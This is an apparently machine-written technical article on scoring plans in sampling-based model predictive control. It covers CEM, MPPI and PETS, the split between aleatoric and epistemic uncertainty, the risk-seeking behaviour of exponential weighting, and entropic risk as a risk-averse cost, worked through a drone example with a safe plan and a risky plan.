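# Risk-averse planning in model-based control: scoring plans by the spread of their predicted outcomes

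## How a sampling-based planner predicts and scores outcomes

Model-based control steers a machine, such as a drone or a robot arm, by predicting what its possible actions would lead to and then choosing among them. The predictions come from a model of the machine and its surroundings, which engineers can derive from physics or a neural network can learn from recorded experience. Learned models are now mostly called "world models". *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for any internal model that predicts how an environment changes and how an agent's actions affect the change. The controller assigns a cost to each predicted outcome, based on factors such as the distance left to the target, the energy used or the damage from a crash. It then searches for a sequence of future actions, called a plan, with a low predicted cost.

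Predictions are uncertain, so one plan can have many possible outcomes. A drone flying close to a wall will usually pass it but occasionally hit it. Controllers that predict a range of outcomes usually score a plan by its average cost. Risk-averse planning methods also consider how widely the outcomes spread, or how bad the worst ones are. Most of these methods change one small step in a larger procedure that is otherwise much the same across planners.

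### The control loop and the search inside it

The outer loop is model predictive control (MPC). At each step, the controller observes the state of the system, searches for a plan with a good predicted score over a fixed number of future steps (the horizon), executes the plan's first action, and plans again from the resulting state. The usual reason for replanning at every step is that fresh feedback lets the controller correct for the model's prediction errors (Bharadhwaj, Xie and Shkurti, 2020, *Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization*).

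Searching for a good plan is the hard part. For a robot with six motors and a horizon of 30 steps, a plan is a list of 180 numbers, and the cost can jump when the robot touches something, which makes it hard to improve the plan by following the slope of the cost. Sampling-based planners draw many plans at random, run each one through the model to produce an imagined trajectory, or rollout, and use the rollouts' costs to decide where to draw next. This procedure doesn't require slopes.

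The cross-entropy method (CEM) is one such search. It starts from a Gaussian distribution over plans, with a mean and a variance for every action at every step of the horizon, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a batch of plans from the distribution.
2. Roll each plan out through the model and add up its cost.
3. Keep the cheapest few and drop the others.
4. Reset the means and variances to match the plans that survived, and go back to 1.

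After a set number of rounds, the distribution has narrowed around a good plan, and the controller executes that plan's first action. In toy experiments with a point mass moving around obstacles, Bharadhwaj and colleagues ran 10 rounds of 20 plans each and kept 4 plans per round, so choosing each action took about 200 rollouts.

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, tested whether CEM's repeated refitting improves planning on the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. They planned with the simulator itself instead of a learned model, so that only the search method could affect the result. CEM sampled 2,500 plans in five rounds of 500, while the other method drew all 2,500 at random in one round. CEM earned significantly more reward. It uses the costs only to rank the plans, so the scoring rule affects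 the search only through the order it gives them.

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) keeps every plan and gives each one a weight. Williams, Aldrich and Theodorou (2015), in *Model Predictive Path Integral Control using Covariance Variable Importance Sampling*, developed it for fast machines that replan 50 times a second. The controller carries a current best guess at the plan. It adds random noise to that guess to make K variants, rolls each variant out once and records its cost S. Variant k then gets the weight

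w(k) = exp(−S(k)/λ) / [exp(−S(1)/λ) + … + exp(−S(K)/λ)]

and the controller shifts its guess by the weighted average of the noise it added. It sends the first action to the motors, moves the remaining actions forward one place, fills the gap at the end with a default value, and begins again. (In the 2015 algorithm S includes a charge for control effort, and the weight for each action counts only the cost from that action onward.)

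The positive number λ sets how steeply the weights fall as cost rises. With λ = 2, three variants with costs of 10, 12 and 20 receive 73%, 27% and about 0.5% of the weight; with λ = 20, they receive 40%, 36% and 24%. The method needs no derivatives, so the cost can contain sudden jumps. For a simulated quadrotor flying through a forest, Williams and colleagues added a term of 1,000 to the cost for a crash.

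The planner uses the exponential to compare different plans. This does not make it cautious, because the exponential does not compare the good and bad outcomes of a single plan, and the algorithm above predicts only one outcome for each plan.

### PETS: a distribution of outcomes for every plan

Chua and colleagues replaced that one outcome with a distribution. Their system, PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), was the starting point for much of the later work on uncertainty in learned planners, and it tracks two kinds of uncertainty.

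Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the system itself. For example, gusts push a drone off course by a different amount on every flight, and even a million recorded flights would not let the model predict the next gust. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data about the system, and more data can remove it. If a drone has just picked up a parcel of unknown weight, the model cannot yet predict how fast it will climb, but a few seconds of flight would supply the missing data.

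Each network in PETS represents aleatoric uncertainty. Given a state and an action, it outputs a mean and a variance for the change in every state variable over the next time step. Training minimises, for each recorded transition, the squared error divided by the predicted variance, plus the logarithm of that variance. The logarithm penalises too large a variance and the divided error penalises too small a one, so the predicted variance settles near the real noise level. Training does not constrain the variance on unfamiliar states, where Chua and colleagues saw it occasionally collapse to zero or explode. They had to clamp it to the range found on the training data.

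The ensemble represents epistemic uncertainty. PETS trains five networks, each on N transitions drawn with replacement from the N recorded, so a given transition may appear twice in one network's training data and never in another's. The networks agree where data are dense, and their predictions tend to diverge far from the data. The variance between their predictions, or ensemble disagreement, is used to estimate epistemic uncertainty. This estimate is imperfect because all five networks can agree on a wrong prediction.

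PETS predicts the outcome of a plan by making 20 copies of the current state, called particles. At each time step, every particle receives the same planned action. A network uses the particle's state and that action to predict the mean and variance of a Gaussian, and PETS draws the particle's next state at random from that distribution. By the end of the horizon, this produces 20 diverging trajectories from the same starting state.

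Chua and colleagues describe two rules for choosing which network moves each particle. TS1 draws a new network at every time step, while TS∞ keeps the same one for the whole rollout. TS∞ fits the physics better because the parcel's weight stays the same throughout the flight. If one network predicts the motion of a heavy parcel and another that of a light one, each TS∞ particle carries either a heavy or a light parcel all the way. Under TS1, the parcel's weight changes from step to step, and the errors partly cancel.

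TS∞ also makes it possible to separate the two uncertainties by grouping the particles by network. Particles in the same group differ only because of the random draws, so the average variance within the groups estimates the aleatoric part. Each group uses a different network, so the variance between the group means estimates the epistemic part. For example, if one network's two particles end at heights of 1.0 and 1.2 metres and another network's two end at 2.0 and 2.2 metres, the variance within each group is 0.01. The variance between the group means, 1.1 and 2.1, is 0.25. The total variance is the sum of the two, 0.26, and nearly all of it is epistemic. Under TS1, every particle has usually passed through several networks by the end, so the particles can't be grouped this way.

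With 20 particles and five networks, each group has only about four particles, so some of the random noise remains in the group means and the separation is rough in practice. In the PETS experiments, the choice of model affected performance more than the propagation rule did. Ensembles of probabilistic networks did best on every task except the simplest, single deterministic networks did worst, and the more elaborate ways of propagating uncertainty brought only minor gains. PETS does not use the separation when it chooses actions. Chua and colleagues mention it as a tool for directing exploration and leave that to future work.

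### From twenty costs to one

At this point the planner holds 20 trajectories for every candidate plan, and therefore 20 total costs, J(1) to J(20). PETS computes

score = [J(1) + J(2) + … + J(20)] / 20

and hands the result to CEM. (Chua and colleagues write the score with rewards and maximise it; only the sign differs.) This is the step at which the distribution becomes one number. It takes up a single line of the published algorithm. CEM ranks the plans by that number and never receives the 20 costs behind it. The pooling also erases the distinction between the two uncertainties, because a cost of 100 counts the same whether a gust produced it or one ill-informed network did.

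The average over particles estimates the plan's expected cost, which is the probability-weighted mean of its cost over all predicted outcomes. A planner that minimises expected cost is risk-neutral. Suppose Plan A always costs 10, while Plan B costs 5 with probability 0.95 and 100 with probability 0.05. The expected cost of Plan B is 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 100 = 9.75, so a risk-neutral planner chooses B. It would choose any other plan with an expected cost of 9.75 over Plan A, however widely that plan's costs were spread around the mean.

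The estimate needs several particles per plan. *VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) states expected cost as the objective, but its algorithm draws only one random trajectory for each candidate plan and selects the one with the lowest cost. This search tends to select plans that happened to draw a lucky trajectory. Plan B would show a cost of 5 in 95 draws out of 100, so its expected cost would have little effect on the choice.

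Sometimes, though, a single prediction is enough. Huang proves that planning on the mean prediction picks the same action as minimising expected cost in a one-step problem where the next state is Gaussian, the cost is quadratic in the distance from a target, and the variance does not depend on the action. The expected squared distance from the target equals the squared distance of the mean prediction plus the variance, so a variance that no action can change adds the same constant to every plan. The guarantee no longer holds if some actions lead to noisier outcomes than others, or if the cost jumps abruptly.

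### Planners of 2025 and 2026

Oberweger, Schwingshackl and Murschitz (2026) observe in *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* that sampling-based MPC remains the common way to plan with latent world models. A latent model compresses each observation into a vector, the latent state, and predicts how that vector will change. Some systems use the model only to train a policy on predicted trajectories and do not plan with it at run time. Most systems that do plan at run time still judge each plan by the mean of its predicted outcomes or by a single prediction.

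One large family of planning agents descends from TD-MPC. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) tested its best-known member on 104 simulated control tasks with one set of settings, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks that agent among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control. Its planner follows PETS in outline, with MPPI as the search. It scores a plan by adding the predicted rewards along a short rollout to a value network's estimate of the reward beyond the horizon. (A planner that minimises costs would use the negative of this sum.) The dynamics model in TD-MPC is a deterministic network, as *Valdi* (2026) notes, so the planner uses no particles and predicts one trajectory per plan.

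Recent planners in the family restore part of the ensemble and average over it. The baseline planner in *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) averages the outputs of two value networks picked at random from an ensemble, whereas the paper's own variant penalises disagreement between the networks. In *EfficientTDMPC*, Evers, Meo and colleagues (2026) train several dynamics networks, roll each plan out through one network at a time, as in TS∞, and average the returns over every pairing of a dynamics network with a value network. They also compute the variance over those pairings, but the planner uses it only when producing training targets for the policy, and chooses the agent's actions using the mean.

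The other large family uses joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn to predict the encoded form of future observations without reconstructing pixels. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) gives the model an image of the goal, rolls each plan out once, and uses the squared distance between the final latent state and the encoded goal as the plan's cost. CEM then searches for a plan with low cost. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) plans for a real robot in nearly the same way, and so does *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (November 2026).

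These planners lose the distribution of outcomes earlier than PETS does, at the prediction step. Their network is trained to minimise squared error, so it outputs something close to the mean of the possible futures, and the planner has no set of outcomes to average when it scores a plan. It then computes the cost of an average future, which generally differs from the average cost of the possible futures.

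Feng, Ost and colleagues (2026) describe in *EpicWorldModel* how a deterministic model can fail when a robot looks for a fridge that is out of view. If the fridge stood to the right in the training data, the model predicts a fridge whenever the robot turns right, even in a kitchen where it stands to the left. Their own model samples several futures for each plan and adds the variance among them to the CEM score as a bonus, which favors plans with uncertain outcomes. They reason that a hidden goal most likely lies where the predictions disagree.

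## What averaging over rollouts leaves out

Plan A always costs 10. Plan B usually costs 5, but one flight in twenty ends in a crash and costs 100. A risk-neutral planner chooses Plan B because its average cost is lower, at 9.75, even though the standard deviation of its costs is about 20.7, more than twice the mean.

Averaging over rollouts leaves out the spread of their costs, but a planner that averages can still treat certain and uncertain plans differently. It can favor certain plans, favor uncertain ones or favor neither, depending on the shape of the cost function, the number of particles and how the search compares noisy scores.

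### Unpredictable states and unpredictable costs

In *Mind the Uncertainty*, Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023) object that the usual average over particles ignores the properties of the predicted distribution, which might have high entropy and lead to very risky behaviour. Entropy measures how hard an outcome is to predict, but it is a poor guide to risk. Suppose a drone is equally likely to land on any of eight patches of an empty field, and landing on each has a cost of 10. The outcome has 3 bits of entropy but carries no risk. Plan B's outcome has only 0.29 bits, because it is nearly always the same.

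High entropy matters only where the possible outcomes differ in cost. Where they do, the average already includes the bad outcomes, because each possible crash adds its probability times its cost. Without the crash, Plan B would score 5 instead of 9.75. A narrower objection still holds, which is that the average weights bad outcomes in proportion to their probability but adds no penalty for variation in cost.

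### Curvature of the cost function

How much the spread of states adds to the expected cost depends on the curvature of the cost function. With a quadratic cost, the expected cost is the squared distance from the mean position to the goal plus the variance of the position. If two plans both end on average 1 metre short of the goal, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5 metres, their expected costs are 1.01 and 1.25. A risk-neutral planner with a quadratic cost therefore already avoids spread of states. With a linear cost, such as a fixed penalty per metre left to travel along a corridor, both plans would score the same.

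Huang also gives the general form for a state with many variables. If the cost weights each variable separately, the extra term is the sum of the variances, each multiplied by its weight, so spread in a variable that the cost ignores adds nothing. Over several steps, the extra term is the same for every plan only if no plan can change the spread of states at any step, as in a linear system with constant Gaussian noise.

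A cost that levels off can even reward spread. The best-known case is PILCO, a system that trains a feedback policy on predicted distributions of states. Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, gave it the cost

c = 1 − exp(−d² / 2σ²),

where d is the distance from the target and σ sets the width of the low-cost region. Close to the target this behaves like a quadratic cost, and far away it flattens out at 1. They avoided a plain quadratic cost because it concentrates on the worst deviation along a predicted trajectory. Early in learning the predictions are so uncertain that this makes the gradients for improving the policy less useful.

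Whether the planner favours certain or uncertain outcomes depends on how far the predicted position is from the target. Suppose the position is one-dimensional and σ is 0.25 metres, the width used for swinging up a pole on a cart. If the prediction is centred on the target, the expected cost is 0.07 for a standard deviation of 0.1 metres and 0.55 for one of 0.5 metres, so the planner favours the more certain outcome. If the prediction is centred 1 metre away, the expected costs are 0.999 and 0.91, and the planner favours the less certain outcome because the wider distribution has a tail that reaches into the low-cost region. For small spreads, the preference switches at a distance of exactly σ, where the cost curve changes from bending upwards to bending downwards.

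Deisenroth and colleagues present this as an advantage because it makes the system explore when it is far from the target and act cautiously when it is near. On a machine in service, the same calculation leads the system to choose a risky plan whenever all the safe plans look nearly hopeless.

PILCO also shows how much a system that minimises expected cost can gain from modelling uncertainty. With a model that represented its own uncertainty, it averaged cost over a distribution of predicted outcomes and learned the cart task in about 94.5% of attempts. With a deterministic model, it still minimised expected cost but had no distribution to average over, and every attempt failed.

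### Rare failures that no particle meets

So far the expected cost has been exact, but a planner has to estimate it from a few particles. With 20 particles, as in PETS, the probability that none of them crash under Plan B is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and the estimated cost is then 5. Exactly one particle crashes about 38% of the time, which gives the true value of 9.75. In the remaining 26% of cases, two or more crash and the estimate is at least 14.5.

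These estimates are right on average, but any single one can be far off. With 20 particles, the standard error is 20.7/√20, or about 4.6, while the true difference between the two plans is 0.25. The planner would need nearly 6,900 particles for this one plan to bring the standard error down to 0.25.

Fewer particles are needed to show that a crash is possible. Plan B needs 59 for a 95% chance that at least one crashes. If the crash had a probability of one in a thousand, the plan would need about 3,000. Sampling-based planners score hundreds of plans several times a second, so failures that rare will usually be missing from the scores. A risk-averse score computed from the same 20 particles would miss them too, because it can only reweight the sampled costs.

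### Lucky estimates in the search

The search makes the sampling error worse because it picks the plans with the lowest scores. A score can be low because the plan is good or because its particles happened to have good outcomes.

Suppose CEM draws 500 plans and keeps the 50 with the lowest scores, where a plan's score is its average cost over its own 20 particles. Half of the plans are copies of Plan A, and half are copies of a riskier version of Plan B that crashes with probability 0.10. The risky plan's expected cost is 14.5, so a risk-neutral planner ought to reject it. But among its 250 copies, about 30 show no crash and score 5, and about 68 show one crash and score 9.75. That is roughly 98 copies scoring below 10, more than enough to fill all 50 places. CEM then refits its distribution to risky plans only, which is a failure even by the risk-neutral standard.

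Using more particles per plan helps because it reduces the effect of chance on each score. Drawing more plans also produces more scores that are high by chance, so it does not help.

A remedy that needs less computation is to reuse the same random numbers for every plan, so that particle 7 meets the same gusts whichever plan it follows. Differences between scores then come mostly from the plans. If the same gusts crash every copy of the risky plan, all 250 copies receive the same score. That score beats Plan A's only when at most one of the 20 shared draws contains a fatal gust, which has a probability of about 39%, whereas the wrong choice was almost certain with independent draws.

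Shared draws do not remove the other sampling error. If no draw contains a fatal gust, every plan looks safe. The search may also fit its plan to the gusts in the set, for instance by timing a pass close to a wall for a moment when all 20 draws happen to be calm. Drawing a new shared set for each round of the search limits this. None of these measures corrects the errors of a learned model. The search exploits those errors in a similar way, and adding particles does not average them out.

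### When exponential weights favour luck

MPPI gives each rollout a weight that falls exponentially with its cost, and Sacks and Boots (2022), in *Learning Sampling Distributions for Model Predictive Control*, describe it as optimising a risk-seeking objective. The derivation comes from Wagener, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *An Online Learning Approach to Model Predictive Control*. They start from the objective

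−log E[exp(−C/λ)],

where C is the cost of a rollout and the expectation covers both the randomly sampled plans and the random trajectories that the model generates for them. A full step of their general update rule on this objective, estimated with one trajectory per plan, gives exactly the MPPI update.

Multiplying the objective by λ gives the entropic risk of a cost J, (1/θ) log E[exp(θJ)], with θ = −1/λ. This formula is risk-averse when θ is positive, but here θ is negative, which makes it risk-seeking. When λ is large compared with the spread of costs, the score is close to the expected cost minus the variance of the cost divided by 2λ. (Wagener and colleagues print λ in place of 2λ.) For the same expected cost, a plan with higher variance therefore gets a lower, and so better, score.

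At θ = −0.05 (λ = 20), Plan B scores about 6.02 and Plan A still scores 10, although their expected costs differ by only 0.25. The exponential gives the crash so little weight that its size hardly matters. If the crash cost a million instead of 100, Plan B's expected cost would rise to about 50,005, but its exponential score would rise only to 6.03.

CEM has a counterpart to this. Wagener and colleagues show that CEM maximises the probability that a rollout's cost falls below a threshold, which in practice is the highest cost among the plans it keeps. Suppose each plan gets one random rollout. If the threshold is between 5 and 10, Plan B falls below it with probability 0.95 and Plan A never does. If the threshold is between 10 and 100, Plan A always falls below it, while Plan B still does so with probability 0.95. As the threshold tightens during the search, CEM therefore switches from favouring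 the safe Plan A to favouring the riskier Plan B.

Researchers who treat control as probabilistic inference found the same behaviour. Their method assumes a good outcome and computes which actions probably led to it. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) warns that, in a random environment, the resulting agent may take extremely risky actions as long as a high reward has some chance of following. Assuming success changes the predicted probabilities of random events as well as the actions. For Plan B at λ = 20, the exponential weights reduce the crash probability from 5% to about 0.05%, as if the controller could influence the gusts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this optimism an artifact of exact inference. Both works describe the same fix, which is to keep the environment's probabilities at their true values and let the inference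 change only the actions.

All of this applies only when the exponential acts on randomness in the system itself, and in many uses of MPPI it doesn't. *Optimality and Suboptimality of MPPI Control in Stochastic and Deterministic Settings* (Homburger, Messerer and colleagues, 2025) points out that practitioners often add the noise themselves to explore different plans, while the model of the machine is deterministic. A rollout then has a lower cost only because its plan is better. For smooth problems without constraints, the paper proves that halving the standard deviation of the search noise cuts the error in the planned actions by a factor of about four, and the resulting excess cost by a factor of about sixteen. As the noise approaches zero, MPPI's solution converges to the exact deterministic optimum.

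Jordana, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Zero-Order Optimization Techniques for Robotics*, treat the exponential as a way to smooth a bumpy cost function for the search. In their one-dimensional example, ordinary averaging over the search noise makes a wide, shallow valley look about as good as a narrow, deeper one, while the exponential version favours the deeper one. They note the resemblance to risk-seeking control. In their experiments, search by ordinary averaging diverged unless they discarded rollouts with very large costs. MPPI didn't need this step because it gives those rollouts almost no weight. This helps when a bad plan caused the large cost, but if the cause was bad luck, the controller largely ignores its only evidence that the plan is dangerous.

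Exponential weighting does not always make control risk-seeking, even with real noise in the system. *Advancing Trajectory Optimization with Approximate Inference* (2021) lists path integral control, the theory behind MPPI, among the methods with an inherent risk-seeking tendency. But *Risk Sensitive Path Integral Control* (2012) starts from the standard form of that theory, which minimises expected cost, and adds another exponential weight whose sign makes the control risk-seeking or risk-averse.

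The disagreement stems from assumptions about the noise. Homburger and colleagues identify the systems for which the exponential formula gives the lowest expected cost achievable by a controller that reacts to each disturbance. The noise must act on the system in the same way as the controls do, the control effort must have a quadratic cost, and that cost must be low in the directions where the noise is strong. Under these conditions the optimism is justified. If a lucky gust would carry the drone past the wall, the motors can supply the same push, and the control cost includes that effort. The motors can't reproduce other kinds of luck, such as a door that turns out to be unlocked.

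Outside that class, MPPI is risk-seeking if every rollout draws its own system noise and the controller applies the exponential to each rollout's cost separately. If the controller first averages the costs of many particles for each plan, Plan B enters the weighting with a score near 9.75, and the exponential only compares plans with one another. Planners such as TD-MPC2 don't meet the first condition because they run MPPI on a deterministic model. Huang's algorithm meets both conditions in the strongest form, because keeping the lowest-cost rollout of many single random ones corresponds to letting λ shrink to zero, where Plan B's score approaches 5, its best outcome.

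### CEM and MPPI under growing noise

*DiSProD* (Chatterjee, Chapagain and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on how sampling-based planners perform under noise. Its own planner uses formulas, rather than random trajectories, to predict the mean and variance of every state variable over the horizon, then improves the plan by following the gradient of the expected reward. The formula for expected reward explicitly includes the curvature effect by adding half the second derivative times the variance to the reward at the mean state.

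Experiments compared DiSProD with CEM and MPPI on three standard simulated tasks (balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a pendulum and driving an underpowered car up a hill) while gradually raising the noise in the dynamics. Without noise, the three planners performed about equally. As the noise grew, reward fell for all three, but it fell more for CEM and MPPI. In some of the noisy tasks, a longer horizon also hurt CEM and MPPI, which fits the view that noise accumulates along a rollout and makes plans harder to compare.

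Giving the planners more samples did not help in the noisy tasks. Chatterjee and colleagues suspect that the tasks were too small for extra samples to help. The way the planners selected plans could also explain the result. The extra samples were additional plans, not additional rollouts of the same plan, so chance would have affected each score as much as before.

DiSProD, CEM and MPPI also steered a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, around obstacles using a simplified model of its motion. DiSProD reached the goal in 95% of runs, and CEM and MPPI each did so in 86%. When the model matched the simulator exactly, DiSProD and CEM always succeeded and MPPI succeeded in 97% of runs, so the inaccurate model probably caused most of the gap on the TurtleBot.

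The comparison somewhat overstates the weakness of sampling. Chatterjee and colleagues tuned CEM and MPPI on the noise-free versions of the tasks and did not retune them as the noise increased. DiSProD also searches differently, and it needed up to seven times as much computing time. Their ablation is cleaner evidence because it keeps the search method fixed. DiSProD with the variances set to zero did about as well as the full version at low noise and generally worse as the noise rose.

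DiSProD is risk-neutral, so its lead came from a better estimate of the average rather than from caution. Its formulas describe the dynamics only near the mean state, so it too could overlook a wall that the agent would hit only in an unusual gust. Chatterjee and colleagues mention that also tracking the variance of the reward would allow risk-sensitive objectives, such as conditional value at risk (the mean cost over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes), but they did not test one.

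## The case for keeping the average and reshaping the cost

One response to a planner that takes too many risks is to keep the averaging and change the costs being averaged. Plan B averages 9.75 because the designer set the cost of a crash at 100. If that cost were 106, Plan B would average 10.05, and the same risk-neutral planner would choose Plan A, which always costs 10. On this view, the averaging was fine and the designer had set the cost of a crash too low.

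### Why risk might belong in the cost

The main argument comes from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between gambles, where a gamble is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the theorem's four axioms, which in plain words are:

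- Completeness: of any two gambles, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a chooser who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
- Continuity: if Y ranks between X and Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Independence: a chooser who prefers X to Y still does so when both come with the same chance of getting Z instead.

Anyone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms ranks gambles by their average utility, a number that depends only on the outcome. For a controller, the cost can serve as the negative of utility. The theorem doesn't require this cost to match fuel, delay or repair bills, so a designer who strongly wants to avoid crashes can assign them a cost far above the repair bill. Once the costs reflect that aversion, a further penalty for spread would count it twice.

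The argument rests mostly on the independence axiom, which a limit on crash probability can violate. Suppose a designer forbids any plan with a crash probability above 3% and otherwise takes the lowest average cost. This rule selects Plan A, because Plan B crashes 5% of the time. If there is also a 50% chance that the operator cancels the flight before take-off, whichever plan the drone has loaded, Plan B's crash probability falls to 2.5%. The rule then selects Plan B, which has the lower average cost. If the flight goes ahead, the drone flies the plan that the designer wanted to forbid. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, build a similar reversal from a constraint on expected reward.

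Continuity rules out absolute priorities. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops the alternative, lexicographic preferences. If avoiding a crash ranks first, no saving can make up for even a tiny increase in crash probability. A drone with these preferences would never take off, because every take-off carries some chance of a crash.

The designer can use the same axiom to set the cost of a crash. The designer judges at what crash probability p a plan that otherwise costs 5 would be exactly as good as one that is sure to cost 10. The crash cost is then 5 + 5/p, which is 105 if p is 5% and 5,005 if p is one in a thousand.

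An older argument for keeping the average also appeals to the long run. Over 100,000 independent flights, Plan A costs 1,000,000 in total. Plan B costs 975,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 6,500, so its total is almost certain to be lower. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such arguments have somewhat fallen out of favour among decision theorists. They still suit a delivery fleet better than a Mars lander, provided that the cost of 100 assigned to a crash accounts for all of its consequences.

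### Costs that add up over time

Averages are also convenient for planning because the expected total cost of a trajectory is the sum of the expected costs of its steps, even when the steps depend on one another. A planner can therefore stop its rollouts at the horizon and add a value network's estimate of the remaining cost, as TD-MPC2 does. Variances don't add up this way unless the step costs are uncorrelated.

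This convenience does not follow from the four axioms. Bowling and colleagues show that the axioms yield a utility for whole histories, so the reward for one step may depend on everything before it. To get a reward that depends only on the latest step, they need a fifth axiom, under which putting the same step in front of two histories may weaken the preference between them but not reverse it. Megiddo (2023) goes further in *Remarks on Utility in Repeated Bets*, arguing that adding up the utilities of separate stages contradicts the von Neumann–Morgenstern theory for repeated bets with money prizes.

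Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that if an agent maximises the expected sum of per-step rewards with a fixed discount, no choice of those rewards can reproduce a curved utility of the original total, such as the standard risk-averse utilities. The result applies when the new rewards must rank all policies correctly. If only the best policy must rank first, suitable rewards exist whenever that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state, but this is little help to a designer who has not yet found that policy.

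A sampling-based planner avoids much of this problem because it has the total cost of every rollout and can apply any function to those totals before averaging them. The problem returns when a value network estimates the cost beyond the horizon, because a network that predicts only the average leaves out the spread of those later costs.

If a system is linear, its cost is quadratic, and independent zero-mean noise is added to the state, the controller that minimizes the average cost is the same with or without the noise. Control theorists call this certainty equivalence. It extends the one-step result that Huang proved to a controller that reacts to feedback over many steps.

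For example, a drone hovering 1 metre from its target moves by u, and then a gust moves it by w, which averages zero. It ends up 1 + u + w metres from the target. If the cost is u² + (1 + u + w)², the expected cost is u² + (1 + u)² plus the variance of w. The drone's move doesn't affect that variance, so the best move is u = −0.5 whether the air is calm or stormy.

Ordinary MPC replaces uncertain quantities with estimates and plans as if the estimates were exact. *Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control* (Moehle, 2022) describes it as applying this principle to problems where theory does not justify it. Walls, battery limits and costs that jump all break the theoretical guarantee, but the method usually works very well.

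### The exponential cost

The exponential is the reshaped cost with the longest history in control. Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, kept the linear system but minimised the expected value of an exponential of the quadratic cost. The best controller was still linear, but it now depended on the covariance of the noise, so ordinary certainty equivalence no longer held.

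If the hovering drone's controller minimises the average of exp(θ × cost), a positive θ makes it risk-averse. For a Gaussian gust with standard deviation s, averaging over the gust in effect multiplies the squared distance (1 + u)² by k = 1/(1 − 2θs²), so the best move becomes −k/(1 + k). With s = 1 and θ = 0.25, k is 2 and the drone moves by −0.67 instead of −0.5. It corrects harder because a gust can raise the cost more when the drone is already off target.

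At θ = 0.5, k and the score of every possible move become infinite because the exponential grows faster than the probability of large gusts shrinks. The controller can then no longer use the scores to distinguish good moves from bad ones. Moehle calls this "neurotic breakdown".

Whittle (1981), in *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control*, showed that a modified certainty equivalence holds even when the controller has only noisy measurements of the state. The controller can still plan as if it knew the noise, but it must assume an unfavourable value instead of the average one. (Whittle's θ has the opposite sign, so a negative value there means risk aversion.) *The risk-sensitive certainty equivalence principle* (1986) states the result as a theorem.

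Taking the logarithm of the average and dividing by θ gives the entropic risk that lies behind MPPI, (1/θ) log E[exp(θJ)], but with a positive θ instead of a negative one. It is in units of cost and ranks plans in the same order as the average exponential. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which works with rewards, derives it as a certainty equivalent: the sure amount that is exactly as good as the gamble. For Plan B at θ = 0.05, the average exponential is

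0.95 × exp(0.25) + 0.05 × exp(5) = 1.22 + 7.42 = 8.64,

and log(8.64)/0.05 is about 43.1. The planner would accept a certain cost of 43 to avoid a gamble that costs 9.75 on average. Plan A still scores 10, so it wins easily.

With the exponential, as with a sum, costs already incurred also don't change how the remaining options rank. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, show that if preferences about the future do not depend on the past, each step adds a reward and multiplies the utility of everything after it by some factor. The exponential has this form because exp(θ(c + J)) = exp(θc) × exp(θJ), so past costs multiply every option by the same factor. Skalse and Abate's proof does not conflict with this because it covers only sums with a fixed discount.

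### The worst case hidden in the formula

Entropic risk has a second definition that looks quite different. If P is the distribution of outcomes that the model predicts, then for positive θ

entropic risk = max over Q of { E_Q[J] − (1/θ) KL(Q‖P) }.

Here Q is any other distribution over the same outcomes, and KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q departs from P. An imaginary adversary chooses Q to maximize the plan's expected cost minus a penalty of 1/θ per unit of divergence. A larger θ lowers this penalty, so the adversary can shift the odds further.

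To see why the definitions agree, let Q* be the distribution that multiplies each outcome's probability by exp(θJ) and rescales the results to sum to one. Substituting Q* into the formula for the divergence shows that the expression in braces equals the entropic risk minus KL(Q‖Q*)/θ. A divergence is never negative, and this one is zero only when Q = Q*, so the adversary's best choice is Q*, which makes the expression equal to the entropic risk.

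For Plan B at θ = 0.05, Q* raises the crash probability from 0.05 to about 0.86. The expected cost under Q* is 86.6, and subtracting the adversary's penalty of 43.5 again gives 43.1. A designer can therefore read the score as reflecting either trust in the model and a strong dislike of crashes, or a suspicion that the model understates the chance of a crash.

*Approximation of risk-averse optimal feedback control* (2025) gives the limits: entropic risk rises with θ from the mean cost to the worst possible cost. For small θ it is close to the mean plus θ/2 times the variance. Plan B's cost has a variance of about 429, which gives these values:

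| θ | Entropic risk of Plan B | Mean + (θ/2) × variance | Crash probability under Q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.97 | 9.96 | 0.055 |
| 0.01 | 12.6 | 11.9 | 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 43.1 | 20.5 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 94.0 | 116.9 | above 0.99 |

The planner switches from Plan B to Plan A at a θ of only about 0.0011, where the approximation is still good. At θ = 0.05, the approximation is less than half the true value, because the variance does not show that all the danger lies on one side. At θ = 0.5, the approximation exceeds 100, Plan B's maximum possible cost.

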